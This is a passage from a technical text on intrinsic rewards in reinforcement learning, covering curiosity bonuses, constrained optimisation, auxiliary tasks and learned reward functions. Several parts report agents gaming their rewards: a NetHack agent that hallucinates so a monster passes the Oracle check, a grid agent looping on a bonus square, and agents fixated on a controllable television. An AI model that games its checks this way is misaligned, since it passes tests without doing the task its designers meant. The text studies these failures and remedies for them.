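*Montezuma's Revenge* became the standard test because the player has to get past ladders, ropes and moving enemies before scoring. After 50 million frames, Bellemare's agent with pseudo-counts had explored 15 of the first level's 24 rooms, while the same agent without the bonus had explored 2. In 2018 Yuri Burda, Harrison Edwards, Amos Storkey and Oleg Klimov introduced random network distillation and reported an average score of 8,152 in the game, against 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without the bonus. In *Pitfall!*, another game with rare rewards, neither version scored above zero.

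Those agents also received the game's score as a reward. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) instead trained agents on prediction error alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. They used the score only to evaluate the agents. They also hid the end of each episode from the learner, because an incentive to stay alive is already a strong hint about how to play. In *Breakout*, for example, a reward of 1 for every step survived is enough to produce high scores.

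Agents with Pathak's features scored higher than random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games, and agents with random features did so in 70 per cent. An agent trained with a large enough batch discovered 11 levels of *Super Mario Bros.* without any reward for progress. When curious agents controlled both paddles in *Pong*, the rallies grew so long that they crashed the emulator. Missing the ball would have ended the rally, and neither agent was rewarded for winning.

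Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers deliberately put new sights along the route to success, so agents that seek novelty tend to score well. The evidence therefore applies mainly to worlds that people built to be interesting. Even in such games, curious agents sometimes did worse than random play, and they cite *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey* as games where exploring does not lead to a higher score.

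The television experiment used a 3D maze of nine rooms, with a core reward of 1 in the room farthest from the start. The agent never found the goal without curiosity, but typically learned to reach it every time when curiosity was added. Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that switched to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, though in some long runs agents still came to collect the core reward consistently. That reward was still part of the total, so training could strengthen the route to the goal once an agent had found it by chance.

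Pathak's features can filter out a television that flickers by itself, but not one the agent controls with a remote, because the picture then depends on the agent's actions. Metoyer (2026) adds in *Satisfied, Not Solving* that there is no limit to the total reward an agent can collect from prediction error. Burda and colleagues had not seen the problem in their games and built the maze to demonstrate it, so their result shows that the trap works, but not how common such traps are in ordinary environments.

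### Why the most curious policy may learn less

A curious agent that gathers little information may have learned badly. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) rule out this explanation in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* by working out mathematically which policies maximise each reward.

One example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent permanently chooses one of two modes. In *inspection* mode, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display turns off. In *play* mode, the display stays on, and pressing buttons makes it show digits and colours according to a random rule that the agent already knows. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes.

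An inspecting agent can reproduce the experience of any playing agent, because it hears the alarm and can generate its own digits and colours from the known rule. A playing agent can't reproduce an inspecting agent's experience, because however long the alarm has been silent, it may still ring later or may never ring. If a policy inspects with probability *s*, the best reconstruction of the missing answer has a worst-case error of (1 − *s*)/2, which is zero if the agent always inspects and one half if it never does.

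Several intrinsic rewards nevertheless favour play:

- With a pseudo-count bonus, every best policy skips inspection when the total covers 64 steps or more, because the display keeps producing varied observations.
- With a reward for surprise, every best policy skips inspection at any discount factor below 1, because the display's output stays random.
- With empowerment, the long-run average is (1 − *s*)/2 bits per step, so the best policy never inspects and keeps a display that responds to its buttons.

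In separate examples, one other exploration objective led to policies that read an unknown bit only a third of the time, and another led to policies that read one at most half the time.

Information gain does better, but the result depends on how it is summed over time. Viteri and colleagues construct cases in which maximising an information-gain objective gathers inferior evidence. They also prove that the undiscounted total always ranks a strictly better explorer higher, provided there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each a nonzero initial probability. This guarantee no longer holds with discounting. With γ = 0.9, for example, one bit now is worth more than 1.2 bits two steps later, which are discounted to 0.81 × 1.2 ≈ 0.97.

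These results concern optimal policies in purpose-built worlds, and Viteri and colleagues don't claim that a learning agent would end up with such policies. An agent may also gather useful evidence during training that its final policy would not collect, but more training can't fix an objective that is maximized by the wrong policy.

### How a bonus can change the best policy

Most systems add the intrinsic reward to the core reward:

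$$r = r^{\text{core}}+\lambda\,r^{\text{int}}$$

The weight λ determines whether the intrinsic bonus reverses the ranking of two policies. Suppose one policy earns a core return of 10 and an intrinsic return of 1, and another earns 6 and 8. If λ is 0.5, the totals are 10.5 and 10, so the policy with the better core return ranks higher. If λ is 1, the totals are 11 and 14, so the other policy ranks higher. The ranking reverses when λ exceeds 4/7, or about 0.57.

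The possible loss has a limit, as it did for a capped penalty. Let π be the best policy for the sum and π\* the best policy for the core reward. By definition π does at least as well as π\* on the sum, and rearranging that inequality gives

$$J_{\text{core}}(\pi^*)-J_{\text{core}}(\pi)\;\le\;\lambda\,[\,J_{\text{int}}(\pi)-J_{\text{int}}(\pi^*)\,]$$

where *J* is the expected return. The core return can fall by no more than λ times the extra intrinsic return. In the example with λ = 1, the agent gives up 4 to gain 7. For a bonus that can grow without limit, the inequality offers little comfort.

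*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a common remedy, which is to shrink λ during training. But a bonus can also fade too early. *RIDE* (2020) describes prediction-error rewards that vanish during training and leave the agent with no incentive to keep exploring, even if it has not found the core reward. Under the conditions described earlier, designers can instead convert the bonus to potential form, as in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and Villalobos-Arias, 2024).

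Until recently, few researchers had measured how bonuses change an agent's behaviour. In *Minding Motivation*, Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) trained agents in MiniGrid with three kinds of bonus, which Metoyer lists as counts, maximum entropy (a reward for varied behaviour) and curiosity. The bonuses raised the agents' reward early in training but also changed how they played. The team compared these agents with versions that used generalized reward matching, which offsets each bonus by the end of the episode. This correction reduced reward hacking in some scenarios but not all.

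An intrinsic bonus adds little when the core reward is already frequent. Malomgré and Simoens tested prediction error, random network distillation and a third novelty reward in a task with dense rewards, and found that these bonuses could hinder learning.

### Keeping the core reward as a constraint

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) demonstrate the distraction with a simple example in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*. An agent earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends at a spot near the top of a map. Along a corridor at the bottom, red dots appear in new positions every episode, so they never become familiar. Agents with random network distillation were drawn to the dots and earned less core reward than agents without a bonus.

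Their reply is to keep the sum but restrict which policies may maximise it. The chosen policy must earn as much core reward as the best core-reward policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_{\text{core+int}}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{\text{core}}(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}J_{\text{core}}(\pi')$$

If the constraint holds, curiosity can only affect the choice among policies that are optimal for the task. In the example above, the agent would not choose the policy with a core return of 6 at any λ.

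In practice, nobody knows the best possible core return in advance. The algorithm, called Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization or EIPO, therefore trains two policies. One maximises the core reward alone and provides an estimate of what is achievable. The other maximises the reward

$$(1+\alpha)\,r^{\text{core}}+r^{\text{int}}$$

The algorithm raises α, giving the task more weight, when this mixed policy earns less core reward than the core-only policy, and lowers α when the mixed policy earns more. On the map with the red dots, α fell during roughly the first half-million steps, while agents were still searching for the core reward, and rose after about a million steps, once they had found it.

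Chen and colleagues tested the method on 61 Atari games, running each method at least five times per game. They estimated the probability that one method scores higher than another across the suite. Random network distillation had a probability of 0.49 against the same learner with no bonus, so adding the bonus did not make a higher score more likely. EIPO had a probability of 0.65 against the learner with no bonus, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.62 to 0.67, and 0.59 against a version whose bonus shrank on a fixed schedule. In some games α fell late in training, which increased exploration, so a schedule that only reduces exploration would have been wrong there.

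EIPO's gain came mostly from avoiding the harm that the bonus can do. In the games where random network distillation had helped, EIPO scored slightly higher on average than the strongest competing version, 436 against 427 measured relative to the learner with no bonus, but the confidence intervals were very wide and overlapped almost entirely.

The method needs a second policy and value function, and it alternates between training the two policies. To save data, it estimates each policy's return from the other's experience, which works only while the two policies behave similarly. Chen and colleagues found less consistent gains when they replaced random network distillation with Pathak's prediction-error reward and kept the same settings.

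The algorithm enforces a weaker constraint than the one in the formula, because it compares the mixed policy only with the best core-reward policy found so far. If neither policy has reached the goal, both score zero and the constraint is satisfied. This leaves the agent free to explore, but it also means the algorithm can't guarantee that the final policy is optimal.

The constraint also doesn't help when the core reward has a flaw, and better exploration may uncover one. In *Motif*, Klissarov and colleagues (2023) trained agents to play *NetHack*, a dungeon game, with an intrinsic reward based on a language model's judgments of what looks like progress. One task was to reach a character called the Oracle. The agent learned to eat a yellow mould that causes hallucinations, which make every monster change its appearance at each step. It could then wait until a monster looked like the Oracle,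 and the task's check counted this as success. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that earlier algorithms had not discovered this shortcut. The researchers speculated that their intrinsic reward let the agent explore deeply enough to reach rarer parts of the game.

### Auxiliary tasks that never enter the policy's reward

Designers can also use intrinsic signals without adding them to the reward at all. In 2016 Max Jaderberg and colleagues built UNREAL, an agent that learns from extra tasks alongside its main one. A shared network turns the screen into features, and the main policy uses those features to earn the core reward. The same network also has to support three other jobs:

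- *Pixel control* divides the screen into a grid and learns which actions would change each cell the most.
- *Reward prediction* looks at three recent frames and guesses whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero. Its training examples contain more rewarding moments than the agent normally meets.
- *Value replay* gives the value function extra practice on stored experience.

Training minimises the main loss plus a weighted loss for each extra job:

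$$L = L_{\text{main}}+\lambda_1L_{\text{pixels}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{reward}}+\lambda_3L_{\text{replay}}$$

This sum adds up training errors on separate outputs, unlike the similar-looking sum of core and intrinsic rewards. The pixel-control policies help train the shared layers even when the agent receives no core reward, but they never choose the agent's actions. On a set of 3D maze tasks, UNREAL learned about ten times faster on average than the agent it was based on and reached 87 per cent of expert human performance.

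*General value functions*, which Richard Sutton and colleagues introduced in 2011, are a standard way to write such prediction tasks. They can predict any signal *c*, not only reward, for any policy π, with a continuation factor γ(*s*) that falls to zero where the question ends:

$$v(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,[\,c_1+\gamma(S_1)\,c_2+\gamma(S_1)\,\gamma(S_2)\,c_3+\dots\mid S_0=s\,]$$

For the robot with the cup, let *c* be 1 at every move, let π always go forward, and let γ be 1 everywhere except at the table, where it is 0. The value at A is then 4, the number of moves to the table. With other choices of *c*, the value would predict the number of bumps into a wall or the battery charge used. Such predictions can serve as auxiliary tasks, and *Exploring through Random Curiosity with General Value Functions* bases a curiosity reward on them.

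In the maze with the television, an agent trained on pixel control would quickly learn that changing the channel alters a large part of the screen. If that change were rewarded as a bonus, the agent would receive the bonus every time it pressed the button. In UNREAL, pressing the button would add nothing to the core reward. Auxiliary tasks don't change the core return of any policy, so a network with enough capacity and training could still represent the best one.

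### Harm through shared features and subgoals

Real networks have limited capacity, and the tasks share it. Let *g* be the change in the shared weights that most improves the main objective, and let *h* be the change that most improves an auxiliary one. A small step of size η along *g* + λ*h* changes the main objective by approximately

$$\eta\,(\lVert g\rVert^2+\lambda\,g\cdot h)$$

The auxiliary task helps when *g* and *h* point in similar directions, but makes the main policy worse when they conflict strongly enough. With *g* = (1, 0), *h* = (−3, 4) and λ = 0.5, the bracket is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so a training step improves the auxiliary task but worsens the main one. Chen and colleagues had this problem when their two policies shared image-processing layers, because updating one could degrade the other. They added a term to each update to protect the policy not being trained.

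The damage can persist even when no reward encourages it. Poor features may prevent the main policy from distinguishing two states that require different actions. A designer can detect the problem by training with and without the auxiliary task and comparing core returns. Lowering λ, or giving the auxiliary task its own layers, reduces both the interference and the benefit.

Auxiliary tasks can also train sub-policies, often called *options*, that the main policy may start and follow for several steps. The choice of subgoal matters more for these tasks. Suppose an option's subgoal is to reach a doorway as fast as possible, and the shortest way crosses mud that reduces the core reward by 1 at each of three steps. The option will cross the mud, because its own reward doesn't include this penalty.

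Sutton and colleagues (2022) proposed *reward-respecting subtasks* to avoid this. The option collects the core reward on the way, plus a stopping value that combines the estimated value of the final state with a bonus for some feature *x*, such as being in a doorway. If it stops after *k* steps, its return is

$$R_1+\gamma R_2+\dots+\gamma^{k-1}R_k+\gamma^k\,[\,\hat v(S_k)+b\,x(S_k)\,]$$

Let the stopping value at the doorway be 5 and γ be 0.9. Crossing the mud incurs discounted penalties of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 and yields a discounted stopping value of 0.9³ × 5, or about 3.65, for a total of about 0.94. A dry detour of five steps incurs no penalties and yields 0.9⁵ × 5, or about 2.95, so the learned option takes the detour. Sutton and colleagues found that models of such options were more useful for planning than models of options that took the shortest path to a bottleneck.

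The bonus *b* can still distort the option: if it is large enough, the option will cross any amount of mud to reach the doorway. The main policy is partly protected because it judges options by core reward and can reject bad ones. That protection depends on having ordinary actions or better options available, and on accurate estimates of where each option leads. An agent that can act only through its options can do no better than the best combination of them, however well it has learned its core reward.

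## Reward functions learned from the core reward

Designers write the formula for a curiosity bonus by hand, and a formula that helps an agent with one task may distract it from another. They can instead search for the internal reward that makes the agent score best on the core reward. This derived reward needn't resemble the core reward, and an agent may do better by learning from it than from the core reward itself.

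### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, stated this search as a formal problem. It involves a learning agent *A*, a set of candidate reward functions, a range of environments with a probability for each, and a score *F* that the designer gives to the agent's whole history *h*. The optimal reward is

$$r^*=\arg\max_{r}\;\mathbb{E}_{E}\;\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\langle A(r),E\rangle}\,[\,F(h)\,]$$

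For each candidate reward *r*, an agent learns from *r* alone in each environment *E*. The function *F* scores what the agent did over its lifetime, and the search keeps the *r* with the highest average score across the environments. *F* can be the total core reward or any other score, including user ratings. If the core reward is among the candidates, the chosen reward's average score is at least as high as the core reward's, because otherwise the search would have picked the core reward.

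In one experiment by Singh, Lewis and Barto, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Only eating raised its score, but it couldn't eat while thirsty. They tried 3,240 reward functions that depended only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty. The best one gave −0.05 for each step spent hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for each step hungry but not thirsty, a thirst penalty of 0.04. It gave positive rewards after a meal. Every reward function that beat the best eating-only reward penalised thirst.

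Drinking is only a means to eating. The agents used Q-learning, which eventually finds the best policy from a reward for eating alone, so with enough time their value estimates would have come to reflect the usefulness of drinking. In a limited lifetime, the agent did better when the reward also favored quenching thirst. Some rewards favored it too strongly, and the agent was thirsty less often but also ate less, which is the error that Marklund and colleagues warn about.

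### What a limited agent gains

*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) attributes these gains to the agent's limits. In its simplest experiment, a bird forages in a three-by-three grid of dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of another. The bird can see the worm and plans a fixed number of moves ahead. From the worst position, it needs to look eight moves ahead to find the reward for eating. A bird that looks three moves ahead often finds no reward within reach, so all its options look equal and it moves at random.

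The internal reward adds a bonus of 1 − 1/*c* for an action that the bird last took in the same position *c* steps ago. Repeating an action after one step earns 0, and repeating it after ten earns 0.9, so the bird searches the corridors systematically. Sorg and colleagues chose the weights on eating and on this bonus separately for each planning depth. The bonus helped at intermediate depths, in some cases as much as two extra moves of planning. It made no difference without planning, because the bird then acted at random whatever its reward, or from depth eight upwards, because the core reward already produced the best behaviour.

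They conjecture that an unlimited agent gains nothing from a separate internal reward. An agent that can carry out any behaviour and maximises the core reward exactly already gets the highest possible core return. The case for a separate reward therefore weakens as agents improve.

In a harder version of the task, the bird can't see the worm until it is on the same square. Singh, Lewis and colleagues report in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that, over a lifetime of 10,000 steps, a bird with only the core reward ate about 1 worm on average, a bird that moved at random ate about 61, and a bird with the best internal reward ate about 409. The bird with only the core reward did worse than chance because its model of the world assumed that its current observation was complete. It came to expect food where it had found food before, and got stuck.

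The winning reward gave a weight of 0.989 to the bonus for neglected actions and 0.147 to eating. In Sorg and colleagues' longer runs of the same task, an agent that tracked the worm's possible locations ate about one and a half times as often as the bird with the best internal reward. Giving that stronger agent the bird's reward, which weights neglected actions nearly seven times as heavily as eating, could not make it eat more often and might make it eat less. Keeping a derived reward after upgrading an agent can therefore hurt the agent's performance.

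Potential-based shaping can't give this kind of help, because the bird has to keep exploring all its life and, as Singh and colleagues point out, the effect of shaping wears off as the agent learns. A derived reward may change which policy is best, so the 1999 guarantee doesn't cover it. As a safeguard, the search scores every candidate reward by the core return it produces.

### Search by selection

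The early experiments tested every candidate on a list, which takes a lot of computation. In another task, where the agent had to open boxes to get food, Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions. Averaging each over 200 sampled environments takes 10.8 million lifetimes, not counting any tuning of the learner's own settings. The benefit of the search was clearest when the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life. The best reward function still favoured opening them, so the agent had already learned to do so when food appeared.

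*Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (2010) evolves reward functions instead of choosing them from a fixed list. Genetic programming treats each candidate as a small program, scores it by how well an agent learns with it, and builds new candidates by altering and recombining the better ones. The paper reports that the rewards it found outperformed the task's own reward. It lists changing environments and varied sets of environments among the cases where such a search is most useful.

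The best-known evolved rewards come from a 2019 study in which Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind trained a population of 30 agents to play a 3D version of Capture the Flag. The core reward, winning, arrived only at the end of a match, so each agent had its own internal reward, a set of weights on game events such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. The agents learned from these weighted events, and from time to time the system replaced weaker agents with slightly altered copies of stronger ones, including their reward weights. Because agents were selected for winning, weights that led them to collect tags at the expense of the match tended to die out. The trained agents won more often than strong human players.

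### Learning the reward by gradient

Selection shows the designer which rewards worked, but not which way to adjust them. A gradient gives that direction. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) used a gradient to improve an agent's reward while the agent is running, but the method required an agent that plans with a model of its environment. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) extended the idea to agents that learn a policy directly.

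Their method has two levels. The inner level trains the policy on the core reward plus a learned bonus. The outer level adjusts the bonus so that the resulting policy earns more core reward. Let θ be the policy's parameters and η the parameters of the bonus, which in practice is a neural network. The bonus has weight λ, and *J* is again the expected return. The inner update moves the policy a step of size α uphill on the combined reward:

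$$\theta'=\theta+\alpha\,\nabla_\theta J_{\text{core+int}}(\theta)$$

The agent can't compute this gradient exactly, so it estimates it from experience. If it took action *a* in state *s* at step *t*, and the combined return from then on was *G*, the estimate is

$$\theta'\approx\theta+\alpha\,G_t^{\text{core+int}}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

An action followed by a high return thus becomes more likely. The outer level then has to find how a change in η would alter the core return of the new policy. The bonus doesn't appear in the core return, so it can act only through θ′, and the chain rule splits the effect in two:

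$$\nabla_\eta J_{\text{core}}(\theta')=\nabla_{\theta'}J_{\text{core}}(\theta')\;\nabla_\eta\theta'$$

The last factor comes from differentiating the inner update. The old parameters θ count as fixed, and the core rewards in *G* don't depend on η. Only the bonus terms remain:

$$\nabla_\eta\theta'=\alpha\lambda\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma^{\,i-t}\,\nabla_\eta r^{\text{int}}_\eta(s_i,a_i)\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

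The other factor is an ordinary policy gradient on the core reward, but for the new policy, which hasn't acted yet. To avoid collecting another episode, Zheng and colleagues reuse the old one and correct for the change in the policy by dividing by the old probability of the action:

$$\nabla_{\theta'}J_{\text{core}}\approx G_t^{\text{core}}\;\frac{\nabla_{\theta'}\pi_{\theta'}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

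The product of the two factors is the outer gradient, and the bonus takes a step of size β along it:

$$\eta'=\eta+\beta\,\nabla_\eta J_{\text{core}}(\theta')$$

### One step on two arms

In a small example of learning the bonus, each episode is a single choice between two arms. The first arm gives a core reward of 1 and the second gives 0. The policy picks the first arm with probability σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so θ = 0 means an even chance. The learned reward is a bonus η for picking the first arm, and it starts at 0. Both α and λ are 1, and the gradients are exact.

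The expected combined reward is σ(θ)(1 + η). The slope of σ is σ(θ)(1 − σ(θ)), which is 0.25 at θ = 0. The inner update is therefore

$$\theta'=0+1\times0.25\times(1+\eta)=0.25$$

Raising η by a small amount would raise θ′ by 0.25 times as much. At the new policy, the first arm has a probability of about 0.562, so the core return has a slope of 0.562 × 0.438, or about 0.246. The outer gradient is

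$$\nabla_\eta J_{\text{core}}=0.246\times0.25\approx0.06$$

With β = 1, the bonus rises from 0 to about 0.06. If the agent started again from θ = 0 with this bonus, its first update would give the first arm a probability of 56.6 per cent instead of 56.2.

The gradient of the bonus stays positive whatever the bonus's current size, so the bonus keeps rising, though more and more slowly as the policy settles on the first arm. The bonus is therefore not an estimate of the arm's value, because an estimate would settle at 1.

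The outer gradient also depends on the state of the learner. If θ starts at 3, the agent already picks the first arm 95 per cent of the time, and the same calculation gives an outer gradient of about 0.002, roughly thirty times smaller. The outer gradient measures how much a larger bonus would speed up this learner at this moment, so it differs even though the arm's core reward is 1 in both cases.

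### Results, and what one step leaves out

Zheng and colleagues added the learned bonus to a standard agent on 15 Atari games. It improved the final results on all 15, and by more than ten per cent on nine, measured relative to human scores. For each game, they plotted the best result from up to 24 settings of the bonus but kept the standard agent on its default settings, so the comparison favours their method. The learned bonus also beat a stronger baseline, a constant reward for staying alive, on 13 games.

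In five simulated robot tasks, the agent received its core reward only every 20 steps. The learned bonus improved performance on four of them and reduced it on the fifth, which used a four-legged robot called Ant. Zheng and colleagues then trained the policy on the bonus alone. The results were similar to those with the combined reward on three tasks, worse on one and better on another. The robots could still learn to move without receiving the core reward directly because the bonus had been trained to increase it.

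If an episode brings no core reward, *G* is zero in the outer gradient, so the episode can't be used to improve the bonus. An agent that has never reached its goal therefore can't derive a useful reward this way.

The other weakness is *short-horizon bias*. The derivation treats θ as fixed, although earlier versions of the bonus helped to shape it. The outer gradient therefore includes only the bonus's effect on the next policy update. If exploring would lower the core return now but make up for it a hundred updates later, the outer gradient reflects only the initial drop.

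### Rewards learned over many lifetimes

Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, extended the horizon to the agent's whole life. A lifetime consists of many episodes. It begins with a random policy and a task drawn from a distribution, and only the learned reward carries over from one lifetime to the next. The objective is the total core reward over the lifetime:

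$$J(\eta)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta_0,\,\text{task}}\,[\,G^{\text{life}}\,]$$

The policy learns only from the learned reward. A recurrent network computes that reward from the agent's entire lifetime so far, including the core rewards, so the reward can depend on what the agent has already tried.

In one of their tasks, each lifetime has 50 episodes, and each episode ends when the agent reaches one of three objects. Object A has a value between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. The values change only between lifetimes. The best choice for a single episode is C, which gives 0.25 on average, while A averages zero. Always choosing C earns an average of 12.5 over a lifetime. Trying A and C once each, then returning to the better of the two for the remaining 48 episodes, earns 19.25 on average, ignoring discounting. The learned reward led agents to follow almost exactly this second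 strategy.

In other tasks, the learned reward encouraged different behaviours that nobody had programmed into it. When the goal was hidden somewhere in four rooms, it encouraged the agent to visit new places until it found the goal, and then to go straight back to it. A count-based bonus kept drawing agents away from the goal after they had found it. In another version of the three-object task, A and C swapped values every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the learned reward began to penalise the object the agent currently preferred, which made the policy less fixed and quicker to adapt.

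Differentiating through thousands of policy updates would take too much computation, so Zheng and colleagues stopped after five. They used a *lifetime value function* to estimate the core reward after that point. Replacing the lifetime objective with a single-episode one hurt performance on three of the four tasks. This is good evidence that the longer horizon mattered, though all the tasks were small grid worlds and the estimate of later rewards can be wrong.

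The team also tested whether the learned rewards would work for agents unlike those used in training. In the three-object task, they reversed the effects of the movement actions for some new agents and gave others four additional diagonal moves. They also used the reward to train Q-learning agents, although it had been learned with a different algorithm. New agents learned successfully in all three cases. Zheng and colleagues explain that the reward depends on how the agent's state changes, so it specifies what to achieve but not which actions to take.

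RL², a recurrent policy trained over many lifetimes, beat the learned reward when the controls stayed the same, because it had already learned how to move around. With reversed controls it did poorly, and the learned reward did better. These tests changed the agent and the effects of its actions, but the objects' values still came from the same ranges, so the tests don't show that the reward would transfer to a different kind of task.

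### Correcting a badly designed bonus

Two-level learning can also start from a reward that a designer has already written. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, combine the designer's auxiliary reward with the core reward and learn how much weight each should get in each state:

$$r(s,a)=f(s,a)+w_1(s)\,r^{\text{core}}(s,a)+w_2(s)\,r^{\text{aux}}(s,a)$$

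The term *f* is a separate learned bonus. The inner level trains a policy on the reward *r*, and the outer level adjusts *f* and the weights to raise the policy's return on the core reward. If the auxiliary reward misleads the agent, the outer level can lower that reward's weight to zero or below.

In a grid world, a designer gives a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and an auxiliary reward of 50 for entering the centre square, which is meant to indicate progress. If the two rewards are simply added, the agent can gain more by entering the centre square over and over. Gupta and colleagues' method learned a negative weight for the centre square and avoided this loop.

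They also compared three ways of using an auxiliary reward on two control tasks. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole, and a perfect score is 500. In Mountain Car, it rocks an underpowered car up a hill, and the best scores are near 1.

| Use of the auxiliary reward | CartPole, good advice | CartPole, bad advice | Mountain Car, good advice | Mountain Car, reward for speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
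| Learned weights | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Simple sum | 498.9 | 9.0 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| As a potential | 9.0 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

The learned weights slightly reduced performance when the advice was good and prevented a collapse when it was bad. The last row is less informative than it looks, because the auxiliary reward in the first three columns depends on the agent's action and the 1999 theorem covers only potentials that depend on the state. If good actions have a potential of 1 and γ is 0.9, an agent that takes one good action after another receives 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 each time, so the advice penalises the behaviour it was meant to encourage.

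Gupta and colleagues criticise earlier methods for taking only one or a few inner steps, which doesn't reveal where training with a given reward would end. Their own method works from the end point. Let Δ(θ, *w*) be the average update to the policy, with *w* standing for all the parameters of the reward. When training has converged to θ\*, the update is zero. If *w* changes slightly, θ\* must shift so that the update remains zero:

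$$\frac{\partial\Delta}{\partial w}+\frac{\partial\Delta}{\partial\theta}\,\frac{d\theta^*}{dw}=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad\frac{d\theta^*}{dw}=-\left(\frac{\partial\Delta}{\partial\theta}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial\Delta}{\partial w}$$

For example, if Δ were *w* − 2θ, training would converge at θ\* = *w*/2, and the formula would give the correct slope of 1/2. The outer level does not have to store the steps that led to θ\*, which saves memory.

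Under this approach, two rewards that lead to the same final policy score equally well, even if training with one takes a hundred times longer. Gupta and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the discount factor used in the inner training. With a small discount factor, the policy responds mainly to immediate rewards, so the outer level favours rewards that identify good actions straight away. The method also assumes that the inner training converges, which often doesn't happen in deep reinforcement learning.

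### New learners and new tasks

A derived reward is tailored to the learner that helped produce it. Gupta and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible reward can make up for certain biases in the learning algorithm, such as the common practice of discounting later rewards but not later updates. They present this as an advantage, but it also means that part of the reward may be a correction for a flaw in one algorithm. If an engineer later fixes the flaw, the correction will still be in the reward and will introduce an error.

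The 2020 experiments partly answer this worry, since a reward learned with one algorithm also worked for another. Those rewards had to help thousands of randomly initialised agents, so they couldn't depend on the details of any single policy. The 2018 method trains each bonus alongside one policy in one run, and its experiments didn't test the finished bonus on a new agent. The most direct remedy is to keep the outer level running so that the reward changes with the learner, as Sorg, Lewis and Singh's online method already did for planning agents.

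A derived reward can also overfit to its training tasks. In the four rooms, the learned reward stopped encouraging exploration once the agent had found the goal, because every training lifetime had exactly one goal. If there were a second, richer goal, the same reward would keep the agent at the first. The penalty that came before each swap would also come at the wrong time if the values swapped on a different schedule.

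How much this matters depends on what the reward can take as input. Sorg and colleagues gave an agent a reward based on three general features: eating, trying actions it had rarely taken, and avoiding places where its model made errors. They tuned the weights in a world with a dark room, where the agent couldn't tell two positions apart, then used them in one where a fan blew the agent off course. There the agent ate 0.078 worms per step, compared with 0.081 for weights tuned in the windy world and 0.034 for the core reward alone. The features carried over because they described the agent's own difficulties rather than the layout. But the two worlds were small and closely related, and Sorg and colleagues call the result preliminary.

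The other way to improve generalisation is to train on a wider range of tasks, and the strongest evidence for this comes from learning the whole update rule instead of the reward. In *Discovering State-of-the-Art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025), Junhyuk Oh and colleagues trained a network to produce the targets towards which agents adjust their policies and predictions. As in the optimal reward problem, they evaluated the network by how much reward the agents went on to collect. The discovered rule outperformed existing hand-designed rules on the Atari games used to train it and also did well on benchmarks not used in training. Rules discovered from more varied environments performed better on unfamiliar ones. An update rule can change an agent in many more ways than a single number per step can, so this result doesn't establish how well a learned reward function would generalise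 if trained on equally varied tasks.

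## Step rewards derived from final outcomes

The two-level methods evaluate a reward by how well an agent learns from it, so improving the reward takes many rounds of training. Another approach takes less computation. It starts from finished episodes and divides the final reward among the steps, giving most of it to the steps that changed the result. Researchers first did this for games and simulated tasks, and now do it for language models, where a step is a line of reasoning and the outcome is whether the final answer is correct.

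### Dividing a return among the steps

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, train a network to predict an episode's final return after every step. Let *g*ₜ be the prediction after step *t*, with *g*₀ = 0. Each step then earns the change in the prediction:

$$r_t = g_t - g_{t-1}$$

After the last step *T*, the agent also receives the prediction error that remains, which is the actual return minus *g*_T.

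Suppose a delivery robot gets its only reward at the end of a four-step shift, and a network predicts that reward after each step. It predicts 2 after the first step, 7 after the robot loads a valuable parcel, 7 again after a stretch of driving, and 4 after the robot drops the parcel. Each step earns the change in the prediction, which starts at 0, so the four steps earn 2, 5, 0 and −3. The actual reward is 5, so a final correction of 1 brings the total to 5. The robot now gets a reward as soon as it loads the parcel and a penalty as soon as it drops it.

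These step rewards replace the core reward. Because they add up to the core return in every episode, each policy keeps its expected return and the best policy stays the best. This holds even if the predictions are poor, provided that the agent receives the final correction and that later rewards count as much as earlier ones. With a discount factor of 0.9, a prediction that rises by 5 and falls by 5 two steps later yields a net reward of 5 − 0.81 × 5 = 0.95, so the agent could gain by raising the prediction temporarily without improving the outcome.

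The main gain in speed depends on better predictions. Let *q*(*s*, *a*) be the expected core return after taking action *a* in state *s*. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a redistribution optimal if, on average,

$$r_t = q(s_t,a_t)-q(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$$

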